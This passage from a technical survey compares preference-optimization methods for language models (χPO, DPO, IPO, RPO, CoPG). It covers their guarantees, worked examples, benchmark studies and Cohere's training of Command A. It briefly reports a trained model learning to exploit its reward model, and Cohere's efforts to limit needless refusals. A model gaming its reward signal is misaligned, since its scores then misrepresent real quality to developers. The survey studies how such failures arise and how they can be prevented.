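The first term is the possible reward error and the second is the penalty on π̂. When C(π̂) is large enough, the penalty exceeds the possible error, and the whole expression is never more than ε²/(4β). The result therefore doesn't depend on C(π̂), so the data doesn't need to cover whatever policy training produces.

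A KL penalty can't achieve this cancellation. For a policy that always gives one response, whose ratio is 10,000, the reward error can be as large as 100ε. The chi-squared penalty on that policy is about 5,000β, but the KL penalty is only 9.2β.

The guarantee requires that the Bradley–Terry model holds, the reference policy wrote both responses in every pair, the candidate policies include the optimal one, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. It contains the same factor e^(2R_max) as XPO's guarantee. The best β depends on C(π*), which a developer doesn't know, and a β chosen without knowing it gives a bound proportional to C(π*) instead of its square root.

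The assumption about V_max implies that no candidate policy has a ratio much above V_max/β. This is a form of all-policy coverage, so the argument may seem circular. Huang and colleagues reply that χPO's optimal policy satisfies this limit anyway, so a developer could exclude every policy that violates it without losing the optimal one. A developer couldn't do this with DPO, because its optimal policy can have ratios as high as e^(R_max/β).

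### A worked example with a wrong reward estimate

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The reference probabilities depend on the number of preference pairs, n, which is 10 in the table. There are two candidate reward functions. The true one gives the response labelled "good" a reward of 1 and "bad" a reward of 0, and the other swaps these. Both give "safe" a reward of 0.5 and "useless" 0.

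The probability that neither "good" nor "bad" appears among the 20 sampled responses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In that case, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the resulting policies are as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 72% |
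| Good | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 94% | 26% |
| Useless | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.6% |

Each probability in the DPO column is the reference probability times e^(estimated reward/β), divided by the total of these products. The products are 0.5 × e⁵ = 74.2 for "safe", 0.05 × e¹⁰ = 1,101.3 for "bad", and 0.05 and 0.4 for the others. They total 1,176, so the probability of "bad" is 1,101.3/1,176, or 94%.

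For χPO, each ratio z solves z + log z = estimated reward/β − c, where the constant c = 3.18 makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratios are 1.45 for "safe", 5.17 for "bad" and 0.04 for the other two. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives the last column.

The true average reward is 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy and 0.50 for always giving the safe response. χPO therefore improves on the reference policy despite the wrong estimate, while DPO does much worse. DPO also lowers the probability of the safe response from 50% to 6%, even though that response usually wins its comparisons in the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of extrapolation may help explain why DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses in practice.

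If training instead settles on the correct reward function, χPO does worse than DPO, with an average reward of 0.62 compared with 0.97. Averaged over the two outcomes, χPO scores 0.49 and DPO 0.50, so in this example pessimism protects against the bad outcome without improving the average.

A larger β would also fix DPO's problem here. With 10,000 pairs and β = 0.11, for example, DPO gives the safe response 98% of the time. Huang and colleagues rule out every β by adding a second prompt, where the best response is only slightly better than the others and DPO needs a small β to favour it. No single β then works for both prompts, and DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of pairs. At that rate, a developer would have to square the number of pairs to halve the shortfall. χPO's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as many pairs are enough to halve it.

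Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the example changes the probabilities of responses that appear in no preference pair, which gradient-based training might not do. The objection would be right if each response had its own parameter, as in IPO's simulations. Huang and colleagues instead rely on a restricted set of candidates, which forces the algorithm to extrapolate to unseen responses. Language models also extrapolate, though not always in the worst possible way.

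### Adding a supervised term to DPO

Two months before χPO, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proposed a simpler remedy called RPO. It keeps DPO's loss and adds the kind of term used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of chosen text. In the form that theorists analyse, the loss is

average of −log σ(β × gap) − α × β × average of log π(y) over reference samples.

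In practice, the second average usually runs over the winners in the dataset. The offline version of VPO also uses the term, which is nearly the same as XPO's exploration bonus with the opposite sign.

The argument that DPO plus the supervised term implements pessimism starts from a game. The developer picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the reward function that makes this policy look worst while still fitting the data reasonably well. The best policy in this game is safe against any plausible reward function and has a single-policy guarantee. The game is hard to solve when the policy is a language model, so in the derivation the adversary chooses first instead. The developer's best reply to a known reward function is the RLHF solution, and substituting it into the game gives DPO plus the supervised term.

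Reversing the order is valid if the set of candidate reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. The set of reward functions that a neural network can represent isn't generally convex, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without convexity.

Their counterexample uses the same four responses and again adds the second prompt to cover every β. When the data contain neither "good" nor "bad", the two reward functions have the same DPO loss. They also have the same supervised term, because the corresponding policies are mirror images and the reference policy gives "good" and "bad" equally often. Adding the supervised term therefore doesn't distinguish them, and training may still return the policy that gives the bad response 94% of the time.

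The average of the two reward functions would have solved the problem, but it is not among the candidates. It rates "safe", "good" and "bad" all at 0.5. Under the average, a policy can improve on the reference by only 0.15 after the KL penalty, compared with 0.41 under either original function, so a pessimistic method would choose the average. The resulting policy would give the safe response 83% of the time and have a true reward of 0.50, which is better than χPO's.

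XPO doesn't need convexity, which surprised Huang and colleagues. This is probably because an optimistic learner chooses both the policy and the reward function to maximise the score, and two maximisations give the same result in either order.

The counterexample disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the supervised term is useless. A neural network can represent far more than two reward functions, including many close to an average of two others. RPO consistently improved on DPO in its inventors' experiments. The term also directly counteracts DPO's tendency to make winners less likely, a benefit that doesn't depend on the game.

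### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. They started from a fine-tuned version of Pythia with 1 billion parameters and trained it three times with each method, using different random seeds. They then used GPT-4o to compare the models' summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. The table shows the share of comparisons that each method won, with standard errors.

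| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The first row is the standard setting for DPO. Both methods perform best there, and their results are indistinguishable. A developer who tuned β and the length of training would have gained nothing measurable from χPO on this task.

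The other rows show that χPO tolerates bad settings much better. In the last row, DPO loses nearly every comparison while χPO still wins half. This agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence, because at the same β, χPO applies both DPO's KL penalty and a second penalty. At β = 0.005, DPO therefore has almost no regularization, while χPO has a good deal more. χPO's policies also stayed much closer to the reference policy. A fairer comparison would match the methods on that distance, or give each its own best β.

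Tolerance is still useful in practice, because a developer can't always tell when overoptimization has begun. With β = 0.05, DPO peaked after about half a pass over the data and then got worse, while χPO kept improving before levelling off.

χPO also received more tuning. Huang and colleagues found that the ratios could make training unstable, so they used a more general function, z^a + γ log z. They searched over two values of a (1/4 and 1) and two of γ (0.1 and 1) for χPO, and DPO had no counterpart to this search. The settings they list suggest that the function from the main theory, z + log z, appears only in the second row, and that the other rows use z^(1/4). The fourth root corresponds to a penalty between KL and chi-squared. Huang and colleagues say that it also has a single-policy guarantee, though with a slower rate.

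### Long responses

The instability arises because the ratio of a whole response is the product of the ratios of its tokens, so it grows exponentially with length. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the response's ratio is about 14,000. If it makes each token 22% more likely, the log-ratio is about 20 and the ratio is nearly 500 million.

DPO's loss uses the logarithm of the ratio, while χPO's also includes the ratio itself, which soon dominates. If β = 0.05 and the loser's ratio stays at 1, the value inside σ reaches 5, where the loss is almost zero, once the winner's ratio is about 96. Over 100 tokens, that is an increase of less than 5% per token. For DPO to reach the same value by raising the winner alone, the ratio would have to be e¹⁰⁰. The extra term therefore makes χPO nearly stop learning from each pair much earlier, which probably explains much of its stability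 over long training.

The same growth is dangerous when the losing response becomes more likely. At a ratio of one million, the value inside σ is about −50,000, and the gradient is very large. The theory prescribes clipping this value, which keeps the gradient from exploding. But a clipped value doesn't change when the policy changes slightly, so the model learns nothing from a pair that it ranks very badly.

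In the experiment, Huang and colleagues also limited the exponent in z^a to 20, which caps that term at about 5 × 10⁸. They justify a cap like this by showing that the optimal policy's ratios cannot exceed 1 + R_max/β. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, however, that limit is 21, so the cap is more than 20 million times as high. It prevents numerical overflow but does little to enforce the theory's limit. Beyond the cap, only the logarithm still responds to changes in the policy, as in DPO.

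The limit is also severe for long text. A ratio of 11 spread over 100 tokens allows each token's probability to rise by an average of 2.4%, and over 1,000 tokens by only 0.24%. A policy can still change its general style within this limit. If one response in ten from the reference policy is polite, a policy that is always polite needs a ratio of only 10 for each polite response. But a policy can't make a particular long proof or program common if the reference policy almost never produces it. The summaries in the experiment had at most 200 tokens, so they were a relatively easy test of the method.

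### Data from other models

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. Many developers use existing datasets, whose responses come from other models. Rashidinejad and Tian, who work at Meta, prove that χPO can then fail in much the same way as DPO.

In one of their examples, the reference policy gives three responses equally often, but the dataset contains many comparisons of a good response and only one that involves a bad response. The bad response may win that comparison by chance. With a probability of at least 10%, DPO, IPO and χPO (with β up to 1/3) then all score more than 0.15 below the best candidate policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The chi-squared penalty doesn't help because it measures distance from the reference policy, which gives the bad response a third of the time, and doesn't account for how rarely that response appears in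 the dataset.

A second example has the opposite problem. The reference policy is already the best candidate, but a good response that is rare in the dataset loses by chance, and training makes the policy worse. DPO with the supervised term also fails in this example, but the proof for the first example does not cover that method.

Rashidinejad and Tian also tested these methods on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, using prompts from HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. For each dataset, they trained one model on the existing responses and another on responses generated by the starting model. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores, followed by Arena-Hard scores.

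| Training data | DPO | DPO with supervised term | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 18.5 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 7.9 | 11.1 / 5.1 |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 22.5 / 13.3 | 19.1 / 9.5 | 13.2 / 8.9 |
| HelpSteer2, own responses | 40.9 / 29.6 | 39.9 / 27.0 | 42.1 / 35.8 |
| UltraFeedback, own responses | 44.2 / 38.4 | 46.0 / 39.0 | 44.3 / 34.7 |

χPO did far worse than DPO on existing responses. The two performed about equally on the models' own responses, with χPO ahead on HelpSteer2 and behind on UltraFeedback's Arena-Hard score. This pattern fits the theory's assumption about where the data come from, but it isn't a clean test because the second pair of rows also starts from a much stronger model. Rashidinejad and Tian were promoting a rival method, POWER-DL, which had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in all four settings. The supervised term helped in only one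 setting, which is weaker support than RPO's inventors reported.

### Chi-squared penalties in RLHF

A developer can also use the chi-squared penalty in ordinary RLHF, with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, this version has a similar single-policy guarantee but doesn't need the assumption about V_max, because the range of an explicit reward model is easy to limit. It needs a small change to the penalty to stop extreme ratios from dominating.

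*Correlated Proxies* (2024) directly compares the two penalties in RLHF. Using the best strength found for each penalty, it trained five models with different random seeds and had GPT-4o mini compare their answers with those of the starting model. The median win rates were close, at 52.8% with the chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with KL. But the chi-squared models ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, while the KL models ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one of them had learned to exploit the reward model.

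The experiment used only five seeds, and a single failure accounts for most of the difference. But this failure occurred at a well-chosen KL strength, unlike the result in the last row of the summarization experiment, so it is better evidence that the chi-squared penalty prevents a problem developers could encounter.

*SquareχPO* extends χPO, the offline method, to preference labels that a developer must keep private or that someone has corrupted. It builds on χPO rather than DPO because χPO has a stronger guarantee. Its contribution is theoretical.

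## Do these algorithms beat DPO in independent comparisons?

Several groups with no stake in IPO have compared it with DPO. The two methods usually score within about three points of each other, and which one scores higher depends on the model and the settings. None of these comparisons includes XPO or χPO, so the evidence on those two comes mainly from their inventors and from researchers proposing rival methods.

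### Twenty variants on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants, changing only the loss function. Li built preference pairs from the answers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct to GSM8K training problems, then trained that model five times with each method, using different random seeds and making three passes over the data each time. The score is the percentage of correct answers on 1,319 test problems, so it doesn't depend on a judge model. The table shows some of the results.

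| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But with 19 independent comparisons, there would be a 62% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if no variant differed from DPO. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performed much worse.

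The spread between runs is hard to interpret. Li later found that the training software had ignored the random seed when ordering the data. Twelve of the 20 variants ended with identical loss in all five runs, yet the full results list accuracy as varying between runs for every variant.

Li then fixed the bug and retrained five of the methods three times each. IPO scored 52.5, 52.2 and 52.0, while DPO scored 49.6, 49.4 and 48.2. These six runs are better evidence for IPO than the original ten. A standard test on them gives a p-value of about 0.01, before correcting for multiple comparisons.

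IPO therefore probably beat DPO on this task, but the squared loss may not be the reason. Li used the default β = 0.1 for both methods, and the same β constrains IPO much more tightly than DPO. DPO might have done as well with a larger β. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K's own solutions scored 54.4, higher than either method.

Li also reports unstable training for three variants. BetaDPO's scores had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, SPPO's loss rose to 84, and CalDPO's loss ended between 10 and 45. SPPO and CalDPO still scored higher than DPO on average. CalDPO's final loss may not indicate a problem, because its published formula gives a loss of about 51 at the start of training when β is 0.1, so the loss would have fallen during training.

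### Larger models and other training methods

IPO lost its lead at a larger scale. The next table shows GSM8K scores for three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The middle column uses the corrected runs.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

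At 7 billion parameters, DPO beat IPO by 2.5 points and SimPO went from last place to first. Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seed bug, so we can learn little from this column about variation between runs. Li also trained the 7B models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In a check at 3 billion parameters, LoRA made little difference to DPO, SimPO or supervised fine-tuning, but Li did not run IPO at that size.

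SimPO's rise is partly due to formatting. An answer counts toward the scores above only if the model writes it in the expected format. With more lenient marking, SimPO scored 81.0 at 7B, behind DPO at 85.0 and IPO at 83.1.

Online training made a larger difference than most changes to the loss. At 1.5B parameters, an online form of reinforcement learning, which trains on answers the model has just generated, scored 58.0, 8.9 points above DPO, but used about eight times as much computing time. Li's summary of the study ranks model scale first, at about 50 points, followed by the broad type of training at about 10, online rather than offline training at about 9, and the loss function at about 1.

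This ranking has two caveats. Most of the effect of scale is present before preference training, when the 7B model already scores 45 points higher than the 1.5B model. The choice of loss function can also lower the score by far more than one point, as SimPO's result at 1.5B shows.

The differences also nearly disappear on other tests. After training on GSM8K, a 1.5B model averaged 59.24 on three general reasoning benchmarks with DPO and 59.26 with IPO, compared with 59.30 before training.

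### How many runs would be enough?

Gains of about two points are typical in this field, so it is useful to work out how many runs a researcher needs to detect one. Suppose that each method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. For a significance threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the approximate number of runs per method is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gain)².

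The value 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. For a gain of 2 points, the last factor is 1 and the formula gives 15.7. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the same runs raises this to 17. With Li's stricter threshold, it would be about 32. Halving the gain to 1 point roughly quadruples these numbers.

With five runs per method, the chance of detecting a true 2-point gain is about 29%, even without the Bonferroni correction. Five runs can reliably detect gains of at least about 4 points, or about 7 with the correction. Li states that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain, but this would require a standard deviation of about half a point, and DPO's was 2.27. None of the 19 variants beat DPO significantly, but this is therefore weak evidence that they are no better. The study could easily have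 missed several real gains of the size that the inventors of these methods usually report.

### Comparisons that tune each method

Default settings can favour one method by accident, so comparisons are fairer when each method is tuned. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned DPO, IPO and six other methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. For most methods they tried at least six values of β, each with several learning rates, and they compared the best version of each method. All training was offline and made one pass over the preference pairs.

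DPO and IPO were almost tied. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model summarized Reddit posts, GPT-4o preferred its summaries to the dataset's in 91.2% of 500 comparisons after DPO training and 91.4% after IPO training. On Arena-Hard, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 19.0 with DPO and 19.1 with IPO. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of the eight methods.

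Gorbatovski and colleagues found that it mattered more whether the loss compares the winner with the loser. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO do this, while the other four methods raise the winner's score and lower the loser's separately. The methods that compare the two responses generally did better on the 8B Llama model and on Mistral, but the two groups were hard to tell apart on the smaller model. DPO and IPO both compare the responses, so this finding gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

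The tuned values of β help explain the tie. The best β for IPO was 0.001 in three of the four main setups and 0.005 in the fourth, giving target gaps of 500 and 100 respectively. At Li's setting of 0.1, the target gap is only 5. The best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.05.

When β is this small, the two losses train the model in nearly the same way. At a gap of 20, the slope of the DPO loss with β = 0.003 is 3% smaller than at the start of training, and the slope of the IPO loss with β = 0.001 is 4% smaller. At a gap of 200, the reductions are 29% and 40%. Unlike DPO, IPO narrows gaps that are too wide, but with β = 0.001 it does so only above 500. A developer who tunes IPO for benchmark scores may therefore choose a β that removes most of its difference from DPO.

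Such wide targets also weaken an earlier objection to IPO. Chen, Malladi and colleagues showed that IPO can leave a pair wrongly ranked if the reference policy favours the loser by a log-ratio of more than 1/(2β). With that threshold at 100 to 500, the problem would mostly affect pairs in which the winner is much longer than the loser.

### Taking the variants apart

A DPO variant often changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) sorted the changes in more than ten variants into seven components and tested them separately. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model for three passes on its own responses, which a reward model had ranked. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, each with and without adjustment for length. The table shows how much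 adding a component to DPO changed the average of these four scores.

| Component | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| Dividing log-probabilities by response length | +1.76 |
| Weighting pairs by the model's uncertainty | +0.16 |
| Choosing training responses by rejection sampling | +0.09 |
| Mixing a constant margin into the reference policy | +0.04 |
| Requiring an extra margin between winner and loser | −0.74 |
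| Replacing the logistic loss with IPO's squared loss | −1.21 |

Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO and IPO separately, so poor default settings don't explain IPO's deficit, but chance might. They report no repeated training runs for these comparisons, and the choice of test prompts alone gives the unadjusted win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points. The result also depends on the judge. With length adjustment, the squared loss lowered the score by 2.4 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge but raised it by 0.4 when Llama 3 70B was.

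Tuning had an effect of similar size. In a later table, Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO further, and its length-adjusted score with GPT-4 Turbo rose from 41.9 to 43.7. An algorithm's inventors could produce a gain this large by tuning their own method a little more thoroughly than DPO.

Zhao and colleagues combined the helpful components into a method called RainbowPO, which keeps DPO's logistic loss and scored 51.7. Because they built RainbowPO themselves, their test of it is not independent, though their test of IPO is.

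Their experiments also tested a supervised term like the one RPO adds to DPO as a form of pessimism. Adding it to length-normalised DPO lowered the average score by 2.3 points. However, the term is supposed to help when the data cover some responses poorly, which may not have been the case here because the model had written the training responses itself.

### An error in a widely used version of IPO

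Errors in the software can also affect the results of independent tests. In early 2024, the AI company Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO, a method that can learn from single responses marked as good or bad. The company used TRL, its open-source training library, and tried ten values of β from 0.01 to 0.9 on two models. IPO did badly at first because TRL had implemented the IPO loss incorrectly. TRL's developers announced in *DPO important fixes*, the notes for version 0.7.11, that they had fixed the loss and that new experiments gave consistent results. After the fix, IPO performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO.

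The old code summed the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, and the new code averages them, which greatly changes the meaning of β. With sums, β = 0.1 sets a target gap of 5 between two whole responses. With averages, the same β sets a target gap of 5 per token, or 1,000 in total if both responses have 200 tokens. A developer would need to set β to 20 to bring that total back to 5.

The same β for IPO can therefore produce very different models in two papers. Gorbatovski and colleagues used sums, and their best β was 0.001, which for 200-token responses is equivalent to a β of 0.2 with averages. An experiment that uses sums with a β of 0.1 or more holds the model very close to its reference policy, which can look like a weakness of the algorithm.

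Averaging also departs from the derivation by Azar and colleagues, which concerns the probability of a whole response. It weakens the regularization for longer responses, and if the two responses in a pair differ in length, no single value of β in the original loss reproduces this effect. Averaging is a form of length normalization, the component that helped DPO most in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Anyone who compares TRL's IPO with its standard DPO is therefore changing both the loss function and the length normalization.

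### Do these tests reach the conditions in the theory?

IPO's advantage over DPO should appear when the labels are nearly certain and training continues long enough for DPO to fit them. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the first condition is easy to meet. The second is harder to meet. Gorbatovski and colleagues made a single pass over the data, which acts as early stopping.

Zhao and colleagues provide a limited test of longer training. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

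| | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.0 | 41.9 |
| IPO | 34.8 | 39.5 |

DPO's lead shrank from 3.2 points to 2.4. The theory predicts a change in this direction, but one this small is well within the noise. DPO improved with repetition, so three passes were evidently too few to cause harmful overfitting here. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train both methods for many more passes and vary the number of annotators per pair, since the theory predicts that IPO's advantage shrinks when the labels show real disagreement.

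They did not vary coverage either. Li and Zhao and colleagues trained on responses from the model itself, which is the favourable case. Gorbatovski and colleagues used existing datasets, where coverage is probably worse, but they did not measure it or compare it with a dataset with better coverage. They also reported each trained model's KL divergence from its reference, so they can compare methods at equal KL divergence as well as at equal β. On the 8B model, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped.

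### The gap for XPO and χPO

XPO needs new preference pairs throughout training, so it can't be included in comparisons that use a fixed dataset. (Zhao and colleagues use "XPO" as a collective name for DPO variants, but they do not test exploratory preference optimization.) The outside evidence on XPO is mixed. It comes from tests by the inventors of two rival methods, SE-POPO and GEB, who had no reason to favour XPO over DPO but also had little reason to tune it as carefully as their own methods. Neither test covers the case where XPO has its largest theoretical advantage, which is when the reference policy almost never gives the best response.

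χPO works with fixed data, so nothing prevents a benchmark from including it. Its main outside test is the one by Rashidinejad and Tian, in which χPO kept up with DPO only on the model's own responses. They too were proposing a competitor. The setting where χPO had its largest lead over DPO in its inventors' experiment, with a very small β and several passes over the data, still lacks a neutral test with repeated runs. Such a test would be cheap, since the original experiment used a model of only 1 billion parameters, and it could settle whether χPO still has an advantage when DPO gets its own best β.

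## Which developers report using them?

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, trained its 2025 model Command A partly with IPO and partly with SRPO, which teaches a model to revise its own answers. This is the best-documented use of either algorithm. Most other developers report using DPO, reinforcement learning or both, and a few report using losses that resemble IPO's. Neither XPO nor χPO has a comparably documented use.

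### How Cohere trained Command A

Command A has 111 billion parameters, and researchers can download its weights. Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025) that it first trained a general Instruct model and then six specialised copies, or experts, for code, safety, document retrieval, mathematics, multilingual use and long texts. It averaged the experts' weights into one model, used preference pairs or rewards to train six new experts from that model, and averaged those too. Cohere then fitted the result to human preferences in a final polishing phase.

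Each team could choose its own algorithm, so Cohere used several to train the same released model. The table lists the loss Cohere used for each part of training, and β where Cohere states it.

| Part of the training | Loss | β |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | SRPO | – |
| Safety expert | IPO plus a supervised loss | 0.03 |
| Multilingual expert | DPO plus a supervised loss | 0.2 |
| Code expert | Contrastive Policy Gradient | 0.06 |
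| Mathematics and reasoning | Contrastive Policy Gradient | – |
| Tool use and agents | Contrastive Policy Gradient | – |
| Polishing, on fixed pairs | SRPO | – |
| Polishing, on fresh responses | Contrastive Policy Gradient | – |

For the Instruct model, Cohere tried SLiC, IPO, DPO and SRPO. SRPO did best across Cohere's evaluation tasks, so the company chose a checkpoint trained with it. Cohere doesn't report the scores, so outsiders can't tell how large SRPO's lead was. SLiC, a relative of DPO that uses a hinge loss, was published slightly earlier than DPO but never caught on, which Lambert attributes to a combination of luck and effectiveness.

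It is also unclear how much this choice affected the rest of the model. Cohere trained all the experts from a common instruction-following model, but its overview mentions only supervised learning at that point. In the polishing phase, however, Cohere applied SRPO to the merged model that became Command A, so SRPO counts as used and not just tested.

### SRPO in the polishing phase

Cohere began polishing with supervised training. The model generated four answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and Cohere trained on the best one. It then alternated between SRPO on fixed preference pairs and reinforcement learning on fresh responses until human ratings stopped improving. Cohere found that alternating helped avoid regressions and made the model less prone to exploiting the reward model's errors.

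For general prompts, the winner in each pair was the response with the highest reward and the loser the one with the lowest. For mathematics, code and instruction following, the winner was a correct response and the loser an incorrect one. Cohere discarded pairs in which the reward model scored the winner below the loser, so every remaining label agreed with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Ranking responses by a single number can't produce a cycle, so the data contained no cyclic preferences for SRPO to handle.

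SRPO's squared loss may have been more useful. A reward model ranks a pair the same way every time, even when the two rewards are almost equal, so the data record each preference as certain. Azar and colleagues showed that when preferences are certain, β loses its influence over DPO's optimum, while a squared loss keeps a finite target. Cohere cites SRPO's self-refinement and its robustness, meaning that the solution doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses. It doesn't give the squared loss as a reason.

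For Command A, Cohere also altered the SRPO loss by averaging log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, to control for differences in length. This version therefore differs slightly from the algorithm that Choi and colleagues derived. TRL's developers made the same change to IPO.

In making the case for IPO, Azar and colleagues argued that RLHF is less exposed to overfitting because reward models underfit their labels. Cohere's reward models instead tended to memorise their training data, and their performance collapsed on a second pass over it. Cohere therefore trained them in two stages, first in a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. In the second stage, it set the label for its most reliable comparisons to 99.9% instead of 100%. The best-fitting difference in reward is then 6.9, the log-odds of 0.999, whereas with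 a label of 100% it would be infinite. Cohere doesn't say why it chose 99.9%, but this label gives the kind of protection that Azar and colleagues described.

### IPO in the safety expert

Cohere's safety team had to stop the model from helping with harmful requests without making it refuse harmless ones, so it used supervised examples to teach safety and preference pairs to teach helpfulness, and weighted the two losses equally. Cohere found preference training crucial for limiting needless refusals, but less efficient than supervised training at making the model safer.

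IPO and DPO performed about equally well here, while SLiC struck a worse balance between refusing too much and too little. Cohere chose IPO and gives no further reason for preferring it to DPO, but mentions that the 111-billion-parameter model overfitted more readily than an 8-billion-parameter one. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to reduce overfitting.

How much IPO restrained the model depends on whether Cohere summed or averaged the log-probabilities over each response. If it summed them, β = 0.03 gives a target gap of about 17, which is tight compared with the 100 to 500 that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best for benchmark scores. If it averaged them, the target would be about 17 per token, which the model would be unlikely to overshoot. Cohere mentions averaging for SRPO but not for IPO, so summing seems more likely.

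IPO therefore counts as used, although its contribution to the final model is hard to estimate. The safety expert was one of six models in a weighted average, and Cohere picked the weights by hand to balance hundreds of measurements. The polishing phase that followed had the largest effect of any stage on how safely and helpfully the model responded.

### Contrastive Policy Gradient

Much of Command A's training used Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) rather than SRPO or IPO. Yannis Flet-Berliac and colleagues at Cohere introduced CoPG in 2024. It trains a model on numerical rewards, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes, and can use responses from any source.

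The loss comes from the formula behind DPO. Under the best policy for the RLHF objective, each response's reward equals β times its log-ratio plus a constant. If you subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward, every response to a prompt must therefore give the same number. CoPG takes two responses, y and y′, computes this number for each and penalizes the squared difference:

[r(y) − r(y′) − β × gap(y, y′)]².

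The constant, which contains the intractable sum Z, cancels as it did for DPO. When a prompt has more than two responses, CoPG sums this expression over all pairs and divides by the number of responses minus one.

The loss is zero when the log-ratio gap equals the difference in reward divided by β. For Cohere's code expert, a program that passed every test had a reward of 1, one that passed a fifth of the tests had 0.2, and an answer without valid code had −1. At β = 0.06, the target gaps were as follows:

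| Pair | Difference in reward | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed, against a fifth passed | 0.8 | 13.3 |
| All tests passed, against no valid code | 2.0 | 33.3 |
| All tests passed by both programs | 0 | 0 |

IPO would have set a target gap of 8.3 for every labelled pair, whatever the difference in quality. The objection that one target can't suit all pairs therefore doesn't apply to CoPG, provided the rewards are meaningful. The two losses are otherwise almost the same. Dividing CoPG's loss by β² gives the squared error in IPO's derivation before labels replace win rates, except that CoPG uses rewards instead of win rates. IPO's loss for a pair with only a label is the special case in which the difference in reward is set to one half. This is consistent with Cohere's remark that CoPG generalises some preference training methods.

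CoPG also generalises REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The two methods make equivalent updates when the responses come from the current model. Most methods that reuse older responses weight each one by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the model that generated it, and these weights can be unstable. CoPG doesn't need these weights, PPO's clipping, or a second network to predict rewards.

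In theory, CoPG finds the best policy for the RLHF objective even from a fixed dataset, provided that the data covers the possible responses, as IPO also requires. Cohere took several steps to keep training stable. For the code expert, it started from a merge of several models, mixed in supervised steps, and then averaged the trained model with the starting model. In the online polishing phase, it added a supervised loss and a penalty on changes to the weights.

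CoPG is a borderline case of a theory-derived algorithm. Its loss follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, but it also had a practical aim, to make reinforcement learning as simple as supervised training.

### The inventors were at Cohere

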